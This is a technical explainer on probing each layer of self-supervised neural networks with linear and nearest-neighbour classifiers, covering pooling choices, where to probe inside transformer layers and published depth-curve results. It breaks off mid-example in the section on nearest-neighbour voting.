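# Layerwise nearest-neighbour and linear probing of self-supervised networks: finding the layer with the most usable features

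## What probing each layer measures

Layerwise probing is a method for finding which layer of a trained neural network has the most useful features. Each layer produces a set of numbers, called activations, that describe the input. To probe a layer, an experimenter runs labelled inputs through the network, records that layer's activations and trains a simple classifier to predict the labels from them. The network's own weights stay fixed. The layer's score is the classifier's accuracy on new inputs, and repeating the process at every layer gives a curve of accuracy against depth. In networks trained without labels, this curve often peaks before the last layer, so the usual practice of taking features from the last layer may miss better ones earlier in the network.

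A layer here means one repeated unit of the network. Most current language models and many image models are transformers, which take a row of tokens (pieces of words or small square patches of an image) as input and keep a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. Each transformer layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feedforward block, which works on each token separately. Both blocks add their results to the residual stream, which is where researchers usually probe. Convolutional networks, the older design for images, arrange their activations as a grid of positions with a vector at each one.

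A layer yields many vectors per input, but a simple classifier needs one. Combining them gives a single vector called the pooled activation. Mean pooling averages the vectors over tokens or positions. Many transformers also have a CLS token, an extra token whose vector summarizes the whole input, and a probe can use that vector alone. An attentive probe trains a small attention module to combine the tokens before classifying.

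### Training without labels

Self-supervised learning means training a network on a task made from unlabelled data. *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (Balestriero, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2023) traces it back through early tasks such as colouring grey photographs, solving jigsaw puzzles cut from images and detecting which way up a picture should go. Four newer or longer-lived tasks matter for the rest of the subject.

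Masked reconstruction hides part of the input and trains the network to predict what is missing. The hidden parts are words in text and patches in images. The masked autoencoder (MAE) predicts the pixels of the hidden patches.

Contrastive training makes two altered copies of the same image, for instance by cropping it and changing its colours, and trains the network to give them similar vectors while pushing the vectors of other images away. SimCLR, a well-known example, adds a few extra layers, called a projection head, between the network and the loss. Users remove the head after training because the features from the layer before it work better on other tasks.

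In self-distillation, a network learns to predict the representations of a copy of itself, whose weights are a slow-moving average of its own. *Bootstrap Your Own Latent* (Grill, Strub and colleagues, 2020) shows the network and the copy different views of the same image and trains the network to predict the copy's output. The training loss has no term that pushes the representations of different images apart.

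In next-token prediction, the task used to train most large language models, the network predicts each token from the ones before it. The same task works for images if the pixels are put in a row and the network predicts the next pixel.

None of these tasks involves the labels that a probe will later use. A loss on missing pixels does not reward any layer for separating dogs from cats linearly. If a layer does separate them, there is no particular reason to expect it to be the last one.

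### Two probes and a depth curve

A k-nearest-neighbour (k-NN) probe needs no training. It stores the pooled activations of all the labelled inputs. For a new input, it finds the k stored activations most similar to the new input's, usually by cosine similarity, and takes a vote among their labels.

A linear probe is an ordinary logistic regression on a pooled activation $h$. It computes a probability for every class, $\mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$, and learns only the matrix $W$, which has one weight for each feature and class, and the vector $b$. Experimenters often standardise the features first, rescaling each to zero mean and unit variance. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compare such probes to thermometers measuring temperature at many places at once. They also note that fitting a probe is a convex problem, so the fit cannot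 get stuck in a poor local minimum.

Asano, Rupprecht and Vedaldi (2019), in *Self-labelling via Simultaneous Clustering and Representation Learning*, give the standard reason for using a linear classifier: it has little discriminative power of its own, so its accuracy depends heavily on the features. A large enough classifier could do the work of the missing layers itself, so its accuracy would reveal little about the layer under test.

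Plotting probe accuracy against layer gives the depth curve, and the layer where the curve is highest is the peak layer for that task, that pooling and that probe. Here is an invented example for a 12-layer image model, in percent correct:

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-NN probe | 14 | 19 | 25 | 32 | 40 | 48 | 55 | 59 | 58 | 54 | 47 | 41 |
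| Linear probe | 27 | 34 | 41 | 48 | 55 | 61 | 66 | 70 | 72 | 71 | 68 | 64 |

The linear probe peaks at layer 9 and the k-NN probe at layer 8. At layer 12, the last layer, the model scores 64% with the linear probe and 41% with the k-NN probe. These scores are 8 and 18 points below the respective peaks, so the size of the drop depends on the probe.

### Information that is present and information that is usable

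By the data processing inequality, a layer computed only from the previous layer cannot contain more information about the label than that layer does. A rising curve therefore does not mean that the network is gaining information about the label.

Write $Y$ for the label and $h$ for the complete activations of a layer, every token or position included. The mutual information $I(Y;h)$ is the number of bits by which knowing $h$ reduces the uncertainty about $Y$, for an ideal reader with unlimited data and computing power. The next layer computes $h_{\text{next}} = f(h)$, and $f$ is deterministic in nearly all networks once training is over. The data-processing inequality then states

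$$I(Y; h_{\text{next}}) \le I(Y; h).$$

Since $f(h)$ adds no information once $h$ is known, $I(Y;h) = I(Y; h, f(h))$. By the chain rule, the right-hand side equals $I(Y; f(h)) + I(Y; h \mid f(h))$. The second term cannot be negative, so $I(Y;h) \ge I(Y; f(h))$. Equality holds when the layer discards no information about the label, and in particular whenever $f$ is invertible. The inequality requires $h$ to include everything the next layer reads, so it does not apply where a connection carries data around the probed point.

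Probing a layer measures how easily the label can be read from its features, not how much information about the label they contain. The raw pixels contain at least as much of that information as any layer above them, so if probes measured information, the best layer would always be the input and accuracy would never rise with depth. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference with a photograph of a lion and a hexadecimal dump of an image file of the same lion. The dump contains more information, but a person on the savannah who had to recognise the danger quickly could use only the photograph.

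Suppose a layer has two features, $a$ and $b$, each equal to $+1$ or $-1$, with all four combinations equally likely, and the label is whether they are equal. The layer holds one full bit about the label, but no straight line through the plane of $a$ and $b$ classifies more than three of the four combinations correctly. If the next layer computes the product $ab$, a single threshold classifies all four correctly. The best linear accuracy rises from 75% to 100%, although the information about the label is still one bit.

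Real networks do this even before training. Alain and Bengio put probes throughout a small convolutional network for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, while its weights were still random. Probe error on test digits fell from 8% to 2% across the network, with the largest drop at the first nonlinearity. By the inequality, the random layers could not have added information about the digits, so the error fell only because they spread the images out in a way that suited a linear classifier.

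Information is linearly usable if a linear classifier can learn to read it from the activations with the labels available. The definition mentions labels because a probe trained on five examples per class may miss a direction that it would find with five hundred, even though the activations are identical.

When the probe is given a layer's complete activations, a rise in accuracy before the peak means that information about the label has become easier for the probe to read. After the peak, accuracy may fall because later layers have discarded some of that information, which the inequality allows, or because they have kept it in a form the probe cannot read. The depth curve alone does not show which.

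Pooling complicates the argument, since most probes never see the complete activations. Let $p$ be the pooled activation at one layer and $p_{\text{next}}$ the pooled activation at the next. The network computes $p_{\text{next}}$ from all the token vectors and not from $p$, so $p_{\text{next}}$ is not a function of $p$ and nothing forces $I(Y; p_{\text{next}})$ to be the smaller of the two. Take an input with two tokens, each a single number. For one class the numbers are $+1$ and $-1$, for the other they are both $0$. The mean is $0$ either way, and the pooled activation contains no information about the class at all. Now let the next layer take absolute values. The means become $1$ and $0$, and the pooled activation holds the whole bit. What still holds is the chain

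$$I(Y; p_{\text{next}}) \le I(Y; h_{\text{next}}) \le I(Y; h),$$

in which $I(Y;p)$ does not appear.

The CLS token is the extreme case, because its vector is the same for every input before the first attention block and so carries no information about the input. All the information it holds later comes from the other tokens. Accuracy measured on a pooled vector can therefore rise with depth because that vector has gained information about the input, even though the network as a whole has gained none.

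### Early measurements

Supervised networks are the simpler case. Alain and Bengio probed ResNet-50, a convolutional network of sixteen blocks, each of which adds its output to its own input through a skip connection. The network had been trained with labels to classify ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, and the probes predicted those same classes. Probe error was 0.99 at the input, 0.94 after the first block, 0.76 after the seventh, 0.51 after the thirteenth and 0.31 after the last. It rose only once between blocks, from 0.76 to 0.77. Inception v3, another large image classifier, showed nearly the same steady improvement.

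Some of the fall in probe error across the ResNet comes from how it was measured. Alain and Bengio pooled each channel over all positions, which at the input would leave only three numbers per image, one for each colour, so an error of 0.99 there is weak evidence of what the pixels contain. The pooled vector also grows with depth, from 256 features to 2,048, but width doesn't explain the whole fall. The error still drops from 0.77 to 0.51 across the eighth to thirteenth blocks, which all have 1,024 features.

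Probe accuracy in a supervised classifier should also be highest at the last layer, because training fits a linear classifier there to the same labels that the probe predicts. Alain and Bengio point out that the training loss directly encourages linear separability only at the last layer, and that any separability in earlier layers is a by-product. They were surprised by how regular this by-product was.

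Self-supervised networks lack that pressure, and their curves looked different from the start. Earlier in 2016, in *Colorful Image Colorization*, Richard Zhang, Phillip Isola and Alexei Efros trained AlexNet, a network with five convolutional layers (conv1 to conv5), to predict a photograph's colours from its grey version. They then froze the network and trained linear classifiers on each convolutional layer to predict ImageNet classes. To keep the comparison between layers roughly fair, they shrank each layer's grid until fewer than 10,000 features remained. Training linear classifiers on each frozen layer was the standard test of new self-supervised methods for some years.

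The figures below are percentages of ImageNet images classified correctly. They are historical, and current models score far higher. *Split-Brain Autoencoders* (Zhang, Isola and Efros, 2016) reports the first six rows, and *Steering Self-Supervised Feature Learning Beyond Local Pixel Statistics* (Jenni, Jin and Favaro, 2020) lists the last two.

| Training of the AlexNet | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 | Peak |
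|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet labels | 19.3 | 36.3 | 44.2 | 48.3 | 50.5 | conv5 |
| None (random weights) | 11.6 | 17.1 | 16.9 | 16.3 | 14.1 | conv2 |
| Reproduce the input (autoencoder) | 12.9 | 20.1 | 18.5 | 15.1 | 11.5 | conv2 |
| Fill in a missing region | 14.1 | 20.7 | 21.0 | 19.8 | 15.5 | conv3 |
| Predict colour from grey | 13.1 | 24.8 | 31.0 | 32.6 | 31.8 | conv4 |
| Predict colour from grey and grey from colour (split-brain) | 17.7 | 29.3 | 35.4 | 35.2 | 32.8 | conv3 |
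| Detect rotation | 18.8 | 31.7 | 38.7 | 38.2 | 36.5 | conv3 |
| Tell every image from every other | 16.8 | 26.5 | 31.8 | 34.1 | 35.6 | conv5 |

At conv5, the plain autoencoder does worse than random weights, 11.5% against 14.1%, so training made its last convolutional layer less useful. A later section discusses why reconstruction has this effect. The exact peak is less reliable than the general shape of the results across layers. Split-brain scores highest at conv3 by only 0.2 points, which is about the sampling error of each figure with 50,000 validation images. The drop of two or three points by conv5 is well above that error, and it recurs across tasks that have little in common.

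The network in the last row is an exception. It was trained to tell every image from every other, a precursor of contrastive training, and its accuracy rises through the last layer, as the supervised network's does. Asano and colleagues list an AlexNet trained with a contrastive method that follows the same trend, with 38.1%, 40.4% and 42.6% at the last three layers. The best layer still depends on the labels. When Jenni and colleagues compare the same methods on Places, a collection of photographs labelled by type of scene, the network trained to tell images apart does best at conv4, with 34.5% against 33.6% at conv5.

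The early peak may not be peculiar to self-supervised training. In *Scaling and Benchmarking Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning*, Goyal, Mahajan and colleagues (2019) probed two supervised AlexNets, one trained on ImageNet labels and one on Places labels, and tested each on both sets of labels. From conv4 to conv5, the ImageNet network improved from 48.0 to 49.6 on ImageNet but fell from 39.2 to 38.0 on Places. The Places network improved from 43.5 to 44.8 on Places but fell from 40.9 to 37.3 on ImageNet. Each network's weights were the same in both tests, and only the probing task changed. These are single networks without repeats, but the results fit the idea that the last layers of a network specialise in its training task. On that view, a supervised network's curve rises to the end partly because the probe uses the same labels the network was trained on, an advantage that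 self-supervised networks don't have.

The best layer to probe can change considerably with the choice of data and labels. Jenni and colleagues trained AlexNets to recognise several transformations of an image at once, such as warping and rotation. When they trained and probed a network on photographs of everyday objects, accuracy was highest at conv5, at 73.7%. When they used the same method on photographs of faces and probed for facial attributes, average precision was highest at conv2, at 74.0%, compared with 69.2% at conv5. Both the training images and the labels changed between the two experiments, so it is hard to tell which caused the shift.

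Absolute probe accuracy depends on evaluation details unrelated to the network. Asano and colleagues warn that earlier papers used slightly different setups, so comparisons between them need caution. In their own results, averaging the probe's predictions over ten crops of each image instead of using one crop raised the same network's accuracy at conv4 from 41.4% to 47.1%, while the peak stayed at conv4. Comparing layers within one sweep is therefore safer than comparing numbers between papers.

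Researchers soon disagreed about whether features also get worse towards the end of networks newer than AlexNet. Kolesnikov, Zhai and Beyer (2019), in *Revisiting Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning*, report that they do not in networks with skip connections. A few months later, Goyal and colleagues found a clear drop in a ResNet-50, which has skip connections. After training on jigsaw puzzles, their network scored 41.2% on Places at its fourth stage and 34.4% at its fifth and last. Training on about 100 million images instead of 1.3 million raised these figures to 44.8% and 37.4% but did not close the gap. Scores rose through to the last stage in a ResNet-50 trained to tell images apart and in one trained on ImageNet labels. The two groups' methods differ in several details, such as Kolesnikov and colleagues' averaging of features from nine patches per image for their jigsaw networks,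 and it is not clear which detail accounts for the disagreement.

Kolesnikov and colleagues hypothesize that their result arises because skip connections can make a block invertible, and an invertible block preserves information even when the training task doesn't need it. They tested RevNet, a variant whose blocks are invertible by construction. Each block splits its input into halves $x_1$ and $x_2$ and outputs $y_1 = x_1 + F(x_2)$ and $y_2 = x_2$, so one can always recover $x_1$ as $y_1 - F(y_2)$. For such a block, the data-processing inequality becomes an equality. This doesn't guarantee that the information stays usable, because an invertible block can still make linearly separable features inseparable by any linear boundary.

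## Choosing the activation and the pooling at each layer

A transformer layer computes several vectors for every token. The experimenter must choose which of these to read and how to pool it across tokens into a single vector. Either choice can raise or lower the scores at every layer and change which layer scores highest.

### Inside one transformer layer

Let $x_1,\dots,x_n$ be the token vectors that enter a layer, each with $d$ features. Most current models follow the pre-norm design, which normalises the vectors before the attention block and again before the feedforward block. Leaving out bias terms, the layer makes eight computations for each token $i$, and a probe can read the result of any of them:

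| Location | Computation | Features |
|---|---|---|
| First normalisation | $a_i = \mathrm{Norm}_1(x_i)$ | $d$ |
| Attention output | $m_i = \mathrm{Attention}_i(a_1,\dots,a_n)$ | $d$ |
| First residual addition | $r_i = x_i + m_i$ | $d$ |
| Second normalisation | $b_i = \mathrm{Norm}_2(r_i)$ | $d$ |
| First feedforward map | $u_i = W_1 b_i$ | $h$ |
| Feedforward activation | $g_i = \sigma(u_i)$ | $h$ |
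| Second feedforward map | $f_i = W_2 g_i$ | $d$ |
| Second residual addition | $x_i' = r_i + f_i$ | $d$ |

For each token separately, normalisation subtracts the mean of the features, divides by their standard deviation and multiplies each feature by a learned gain. A common variant, RMSNorm, skips the subtraction. With a single attention head, $m_i = W_O \sum_j \alpha_{ij} W_V a_j$, where the weights $\alpha_{ij}$ sum to one over $j$ and set how much token $j$ contributes to token $i$. The feedforward block then expands each vector to $h$ features, often four times $d$, applies a nonlinear function $\sigma$ to each feature and maps the result back to $d$ features. Many large models use a gated activation, $g_i = \sigma(W_1 b_i) \odot W_3 b_i$, which multiplies two expansions feature by feature. The last line of the table, $x_i'$, is the residual stream that the next layer receives.

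A linear probe can express the same scores at some of these locations. Any score that a probe computes from $u_i$ has the form $w^\top W_1 b_i$, so a probe on $b_i$ with weights $W_1^\top w$ computes the same score. This also holds after averaging over tokens, because the mean of $W_1 b_i$ is $W_1$ times the mean of $b_i$. So if the first feedforward map performs better or worse than the second normalisation, the difference must come from how the probe was fitted. By the same argument, a linear probe on the activation $g_i$ can express everything that a probe on $f_i$ can.

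Models normalise the residual stream at different points, which affects a layer sweep. The text encoder BERT normalises after each addition, so its residual stream is already normalised. Pre-norm models usually apply one extra normalisation after the last layer. Some software returns the last layer's vectors after that step but the other layers' vectors without it. A depth curve drawn from this output mixes normalised and unnormalised vectors, so a jump at its last point may come from the normalisation alone.

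### Which location gives the best features

*Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou et al., 2026) compared all eight locations at every layer, using more than 144,000 linear probes. It covered 15 vision models with 22 million to 7 billion parameters, including vision transformers trained with labels (ViT), two families trained by self-distillation (DINOv2 and DINOv3), and AIMv2, which is trained with a decoder that predicts image patches and text in sequence. The probes were logistic regressions for 18 classification datasets, using standardised features averaged over the image patches.

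For each of 270 pairs of a model and a dataset, the researchers looked for the layer and location with the highest test accuracy. The feedforward activation was the best location in 64.8% of pairs, followed by the second normalisation (9.3%), the attention output (7.4%) and the first normalisation (6.3%). The residual stream after the layer, where nearly everyone probes, was best in only 5.9% of pairs.

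The usual baseline is the residual stream of the final layer. The best possible gain is the difference in score between this baseline and the best location at any layer. Reading the activation of the final layer, with no search, recovers 41.9% of that gain on average. Searching every layer of the residual stream recovers only 31.9%, even though this search uses the test scores. Searching every layer of the activation recovers 78.1%.

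The search has 96 candidates in a 12-layer model and 320 in a 40-layer model. Some will score well by chance, so part of the best possible gain is noise that no fixed rule could recover. Chance can't explain the 64.8%, though, since eight equally good locations would each win about 12.5% of the time.

The fixed rule is less dependable than its average suggests. Final-layer activations beat the baseline in 63.7% of the 270 pairs. Averaged over the datasets, they helped 11 of the 15 models and hurt the other four, three of which are DINOv3 models. The smallest supervised ViT dropped the most, from 61.8% to 55.2%. Its earlier activations often beat the baseline, so the problem is the last layer, not the location.

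#### Does width explain the advantage?

The activation has more features than the residual stream (4,096 against 1,024 in the ViT with 307 million parameters), so a linear probe on it has four times as many weights per class. To test whether this difference accounts for the result, Odonnat and colleagues also probed the first feedforward map, which has the same width as the activation. The table gives final-layer accuracy in percent, averaged over the 18 datasets, for the 307-million-parameter model of each family.

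| Model | Residual stream | First feedforward map | Feedforward activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT (supervised) | 66.0 | 64.3 | 68.2 |
| DINOv2 | 78.0 | 77.7 | 79.3 |
| DINOv3 | 79.8 | 79.1 | 80.2 |
| AIMv2 | 79.4 | 78.5 | 80.2 |

The wide first map does worse than the narrow residual stream in all four, and the researchers conclude that greater width alone cannot explain the gains. This control rules out an effect of having more columns in the data, but not an effect of having more independent features to choose from. The first map is a linear function of a $d$-dimensional vector, so at most $d$ of its $h$ features are independent, and a linear probe can do no more with them than with the output of the second normalisation. The activation is nonlinear, so up to $h$ features can be independent after it.

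Even an untrained nonlinear expansion can help a linear classifier, as in Alain and Bengio's network with random weights. Two other controls would be more informative here. One replaces $W_1$ with a random matrix of the same size and keeps the nonlinearity. The other compresses the activation to $d$ features before probing it. Until someone runs them, it seems likely that width, combined with the nonlinearity, explains part of the advantage.

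Pooling probably adds to it. The mean of $\sigma(u_i)$ over an image's patches measures how strongly each of $h$ features responded across the image. Averaging the $u_i$ before applying $\sigma$ would let positive and negative values cancel, as in the earlier example with two tokens and absolute values.

#### Language models

The same study found a different best location for text. The nine language models come from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families and have 1 to 12 billion parameters. On 24 text classification tasks in 31 languages, the second normalisation was best for eight of the nine models, and the residual stream after the layer was best for none. For the ninth, Gemma 3 4B, the best location was the first feedforward map, which is a linear function of the second normalisation.

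The best layer was between 50% and 70% of the way through the network. Reading the second normalisation at 60% depth recovered 86.0% of the best possible gain, compared with 39.3% for the best layer of the residual stream. Its accuracy was 2.4 points higher on average than that of the final residual stream. Reading the residual stream at 60% depth improved accuracy by only about half a point, so most of the improvement comes from using the second normalisation rather than from the change in depth. The 86% is somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose 60% as the average best depth for the same models and tasks.

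Normalisation could help in two ways that have little to do with what the layer has computed. It gives all token vectors a similar length, so a few very large ones cannot dominate the average, and it puts the features on a moderate scale before the probe is fitted. The scale may matter a good deal for Odonnat and colleagues' language probes, which used a fixed penalty and at most 100 fitting steps. They describe standardising the features for their vision probes but not for their language probes. Standardising the residual stream before probing might close some of the gap.

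The study also trained its vision probes on whole training sets, mostly thousands of images, but its language probes on only 8 to 16 examples per label. A probe on a wide activation has more weights to fit, which is easier with many labelled examples. It would therefore be premature to conclude that the best location depends on whether the input is images or text.

### Turning many tokens into one vector

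At the chosen location, the layer yields vectors $x_1,\dots,x_n$. Concatenating them would keep everything, but an image with 196 patches and 768 features per patch would then have 150,528 features, too many for most labelled datasets. Texts of different lengths would also give vectors of different lengths. Experimenters therefore use a smaller summary.

**Mean over content tokens.** If $C$ is the set of tokens that stand for actual pieces of the input, the pooled activation is

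$$p = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{i \in C} x_i.$$

A linear score on the mean-pooled vector $p$ is the average of the scores that the same weights give to each token, since $w^\top p = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{i\in C} w^\top x_i$. Mean pooling therefore uses evidence from every token, even if attention has not gathered that evidence in any one of them. But it dilutes a signal held by only one or two tokens out of hundreds.

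Choosing $C$ takes some care because some tokens don't correspond to any part of the input. Software pads short texts with filler tokens so that all texts in a batch have the same length. If a 10-token sentence shares a batch with a 50-token one, a mean over all 50 positions puts 80% of its weight on padding, and the sentence's vector depends on what else is in the batch. Some image models add register tokens, which are learned tokens that correspond to no patch and that the network can use to store information about the whole image. DINOv3 has four of them besides its CLS token, so a 224-pixel image with 16-pixel patches produces 201 tokens, of which 196 are content. Odonnat and colleagues left out padding, registers, the CLS token and beginning- and end-of-text markers, which let them treat models with and without these tokens alike.

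**CLS token.** Using the CLS token requires no averaging, but it works only if training made the network collect information there. AIMv2 has no CLS token. If a model has one but its training loss never used it, there is no particular reason to expect the token to be a good summary.

**Last token.** Most language models use causal attention, in which each token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's vector can draw on the whole text. If texts are padded on the right, the final position holds filler, and the experimenter needs to find the last real token of each text. The model also uses this token's vector to predict the next token, which may have little to do with the text's topic or tone.

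**Concatenation** joins two summaries end to end, usually the CLS vector and the mean-pooled vector. A linear probe on the joined vector can express anything a probe on either part can, but it has twice as many weights. A fair sweep uses the same concatenation at every layer.

An attentive probe replaces these fixed pooling rules with a learned one. It often scores higher, but it learns a different way of combining tokens at each layer, and the whole classifier is no longer linear in the activations. Its depth curve therefore measures something somewhat different from the curve of a linear probe with fixed pooling.

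#### Convolutional feature maps

The residual stream of a standard transformer has the same width at every layer, so pooled vectors from different layers have equal size. Convolutional networks usually have more channels in later layers. For a 224-pixel image, the four main stages of ResNet-50 produce grids of 56×56, 28×28, 14×14 and 7×7 positions with 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 channels. Averaging over all positions therefore gives the last stage eight times as many features as the first, which biases the comparison towards later layers.

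One remedy is to shrink each grid before flattening it, as Zhang, Isola and Efros did with AlexNet. Shrinking the grids from ResNet-50's four stages to 6×6, 4×4, 3×3 and 2×2 gives 9,216, 8,192, 9,216 and 8,192 features. These sizes are similar, but the early stages retain more spatial detail.

Another remedy is to widen the vectors before averaging them. One can cut the 28×28 grid into 2×2 squares and concatenate the four vectors in each, which gives a 14×14 grid with 2,048 channels to pool as usual. Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues tried this on ResNets in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* and found only a very minor improvement over simple pooling, so narrow vectors were not the main reason that early layers in their networks scored poorly.

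### Why pooling alone can move the peak

The equations of the transformer layer show why the CLS token tends to favour late layers. Each layer adds an attention output and a feedforward output to its vector, so after layer $\ell$ it is

$$c^{(\ell)} = c^{(0)} + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(m^{(k)}_{\mathrm{cls}} + f^{(k)}_{\mathrm{cls}}\right).$$

Since $c^{(0)}$ is the same for every input, all of the CLS token's information about the input has to come from the sum, whereas the content tokens have some from the start. If a review contains the word "excellent", a mean over tokens can register it at the first layer, but the CLS token can't until an attention head copies it over. Later layers may then rewrite the content tokens for the training task, which makes the mean worse while the CLS token is still improving. The two depth curves can therefore peak at opposite ends of the same network.

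Raghu and colleagues saw this pattern in vision transformers trained with labels. They compared the length of the vector that each skip connection carries with the length of the vector that the block adds to it. In the first half of the network, the blocks changed the patch tokens a lot and the CLS token little. In the second half, the reverse was true.

They then used ten labelled ImageNet images per class to probe two versions of a 12-layer model, one trained to classify from its CLS token and the other from the average of its tokens. In the CLS version, the average did as well as the CLS token until the last several layers, where the average levelled off and the CLS token kept improving. Single patch tokens did badly even in the highest layers. In the version trained with averaging, a single patch token did very poorly in early layers but nearly matched the full average at the end, which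 suggests that the tokens had become largely interchangeable. So the best pooling for the last layers depends on the pooling used in training. Both versions were trained with labels, and self-supervised networks may behave differently.

#### Evidence from 25 text models

In *Reading Between the Layers*, Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) probed 25 text models of 66 to 581 million parameters on 13 datasets and counted how often the best layer fell in the first, middle or last third of the network. Each run in the table is one depth curve for one model, dataset, pooling method and probe type. About half the runs use a linear probe, and the rest use a small nonlinear network. Sentence-pair pooling combines the averaged vectors of two sentences, and semantic similarity means rating how close two sentences are in meaning.

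| Group | Runs | First third | Middle third | Last third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *By pooling* | | | | |
| Mean | 144 | 61.1% | 9.7% | 29.2% |
| Last token | 150 | 33.3% | 28.0% | 38.7% |
| Sentence pair | 79 | 22.8% | 38.0% | 39.2% |
| CLS token | 244 | 11.1% | 22.1% | 66.8% |
| *By task* | | | | |
| Classification | 287 | 42.2% | 9.8% | 48.1% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 90 | 33.3% | 34.4% | 32.2% |
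| Pair classification | 158 | 13.3% | 30.4% | 56.3% |
| Semantic similarity | 82 | 13.4% | 40.2% | 46.3% |

The 61.1% and 66.8% figures come from groups containing different tasks. Batra and colleagues used mean pooling only for classification, whereas more than half of the CLS runs come from other tasks, in which early peaks are rarer anyway. In their more detailed counts, the effect of pooling remains when only classification runs are compared. Mean pooling peaked in the first third in 88 of 144 of these runs, and the CLS token did so in at most 11 of 107.

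The cleanest case involves two sentence encoders built on the text-to-text model T5 and trained contrastively to compare sentences. On classification, their median best layer was at 8% of the depth with mean pooling and 83% with the last token. Each figure summarises only 12 runs, but both use the same models, datasets and probe types.

The task also affects how early a near-best layer appears, even among models trained the same way. For models trained only to fill in masked words, Batra and colleagues looked for the earliest layer within one percentage point of the best. This layer was in the first third of the network in 60.4% of classification runs and 3.1% of semantic similarity runs. Pooling must again explain some of the gap, since the similarity runs did not use mean pooling.

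T5-style models trained to restore missing stretches of text peaked in the first third of their layers in every classification run, with either mean or last-token pooling. The median best layer was at 8% of the depth, which is layer 1 in a 12-layer network. The probe may be partly responsible for such an early peak. Batra and colleagues list no feature rescaling among their probe settings, and they trained every probe with the same learning rate for at most 20 passes through the data. If activations change much in size with depth, the probes may have fitted worse at some layers.

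The median best layer was at 17% of the depth in encoder-decoder models such as T5, 54% in decoder-only models, 73% in encoders such as BERT, and 92% in two sentence encoders built on the BERT design. The mix of tasks and pooling methods differed between these families. For instance, the decoder-only models were tested only on multiple-choice questions.

Half of those decoder runs are labelled "CLS token", although models like GPT-2 have no such token. If the first position was used instead, its depth curve should be almost flat, because causal attention prevents it from attending to later tokens. The results fit this reading. In all 24 runs, a layer in the first third came within a point of the best, so the location of the peak means very little.

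Pooling also affects the best layer's score. Batra and colleagues compared the best scores of different pooling methods for the same model, dataset and probe. On classification, mean pooling beat the CLS token in 96.3% of 107 comparisons, by 8.3 points on average, and beat the last token in all 36, by 29.4 points. By comparison, switching from the last layer to the best one gained 3.0 points on average across their encoder runs. They did not try mean pooling on the other tasks, so it may not be the best choice there. On semantic similarity, the CLS token beat the last token in 76.5% of comparisons.

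### A default, and what to record

A reasonable default is to read the residual stream after every layer, before any final normalisation, and average it over content tokens only. The residual stream has the same width at every layer, and most published curves use it. The average doesn't depend on whether training produced a good summary token. If the training loss used a CLS token, a second curve for that token is worth plotting. For a causal language model, the last real token is the natural choice for the second curve. If the two curves peak at different layers, the results should include both peaks.

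If the aim is to find the best features and not just to compare layers, it makes sense to also probe the feedforward activation in image models and the second normalisation in language models. The same forward pass produces these features, so the extra work is mainly storing them and fitting more probes. Someone who can probe only one layer should know that using the final-layer activation lowered average accuracy in four of the 15 vision models.

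Pooling during the forward pass keeps storage manageable. For 50,000 images and a 12-layer model with 768 features, the pooled residual stream takes about 1.8 gigabytes at four bytes per number. Keeping all 196 patch vectors would take about 360 gigabytes. Changing the pooling later requires running the network again, so it is worth saving the mean, the CLS token and the last token in the same run.

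Someone repeating the sweep needs to know:

- the exact model checkpoint, and the image resolution or maximum text length
- the location within the layer, and whether the last layer's vectors include the final normalisation
- which tokens entered the average, and how the code found the last real token
- for convolutional networks, the grid size after shrinking
- the number of features given to the probe at each layer
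- how the layers are numbered, and whether layer 0 is the input embedding.

Layer numbering is easy to get wrong. Batra and colleagues write in one appendix that they include the embedding layer (layer 0) and in another that they use only the layers after it. The difference matters when many of the peaks are at layer 1, because an untested layer 0 might have scored higher.

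## Running a nearest-neighbour probe at each layer

Self-supervised image studies mostly use a k-NN probe that gives closer neighbours larger votes. *Unsupervised Feature Learning via Non-Parametric Instance-level Discrimination* (Wu, Xiong and colleagues, 2018) used it on the network from the earlier AlexNet table that learned to tell each image from all the others. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) adopted it for DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2 and DINOv3. Both papers mainly probed the network's output, but the same procedure works at any layer.

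### The algorithm

Take $n$ labelled inputs with labels $y_1,\dots,y_n$, and a separate set of test inputs.

1. Run every input through the frozen network once, without random crops or other alterations, and save its pooled activation at each layer.
2. Choose a layer and divide each of its vectors by its length, $z = h/\lVert h\rVert$.
3. For a test input with vector $z$, compute the cosine similarity to every labelled input, $s_i = z_i^\top z$.
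4. Keep the $k$ labelled inputs with the highest similarity. Call this set $N_k$.
5. Add up the votes for each class $c$:

$$w_c = \sum_{i \in N_k} \exp(s_i/\tau)\,\mathbf{1}[y_i = c].$$

6. Predict the class with the largest $w_c$.
7. Record the share of test inputs classified correctly, then return to step 2 for the next layer.

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[y_i=c]$ equals 1 if neighbour $i$ belongs to class $c$ and 0 otherwise. The temperature $\tau$ sets how fast a vote shrinks as similarity falls. Any standardisation of the features should come before step 2 and use means and standard deviations from the labelled inputs only. If a test input is also among the labelled ones, the code must exclude it from its own neighbours in step 4, since every vector is its own nearest neighbour.

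Wu and colleagues used $k = 200$ and $\tau = 0.07$. They took the temperature from their training loss, a softmax over similarities between images. Caron and colleagues kept $\tau = 0.07$ without tuning it, but tried several values of $k$ and found that 20 consistently worked best. Other choices are common. For example, *Two Global Crops Suffice* (2026), a study of DINO-style training, uses $k = 10$.

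Nearest-neighbour probing is attractive because it needs little tuning. Caron and colleagues added it to their evaluation because the accuracy of linear probes and fine-tuned networks varied a lot with settings such as the learning rate.

### One vote by hand

Suppose $k = 5$ and a test photograph of a husky has these invented neighbours. The third column shows each vote divided by the largest one, which doesn't change the winner.

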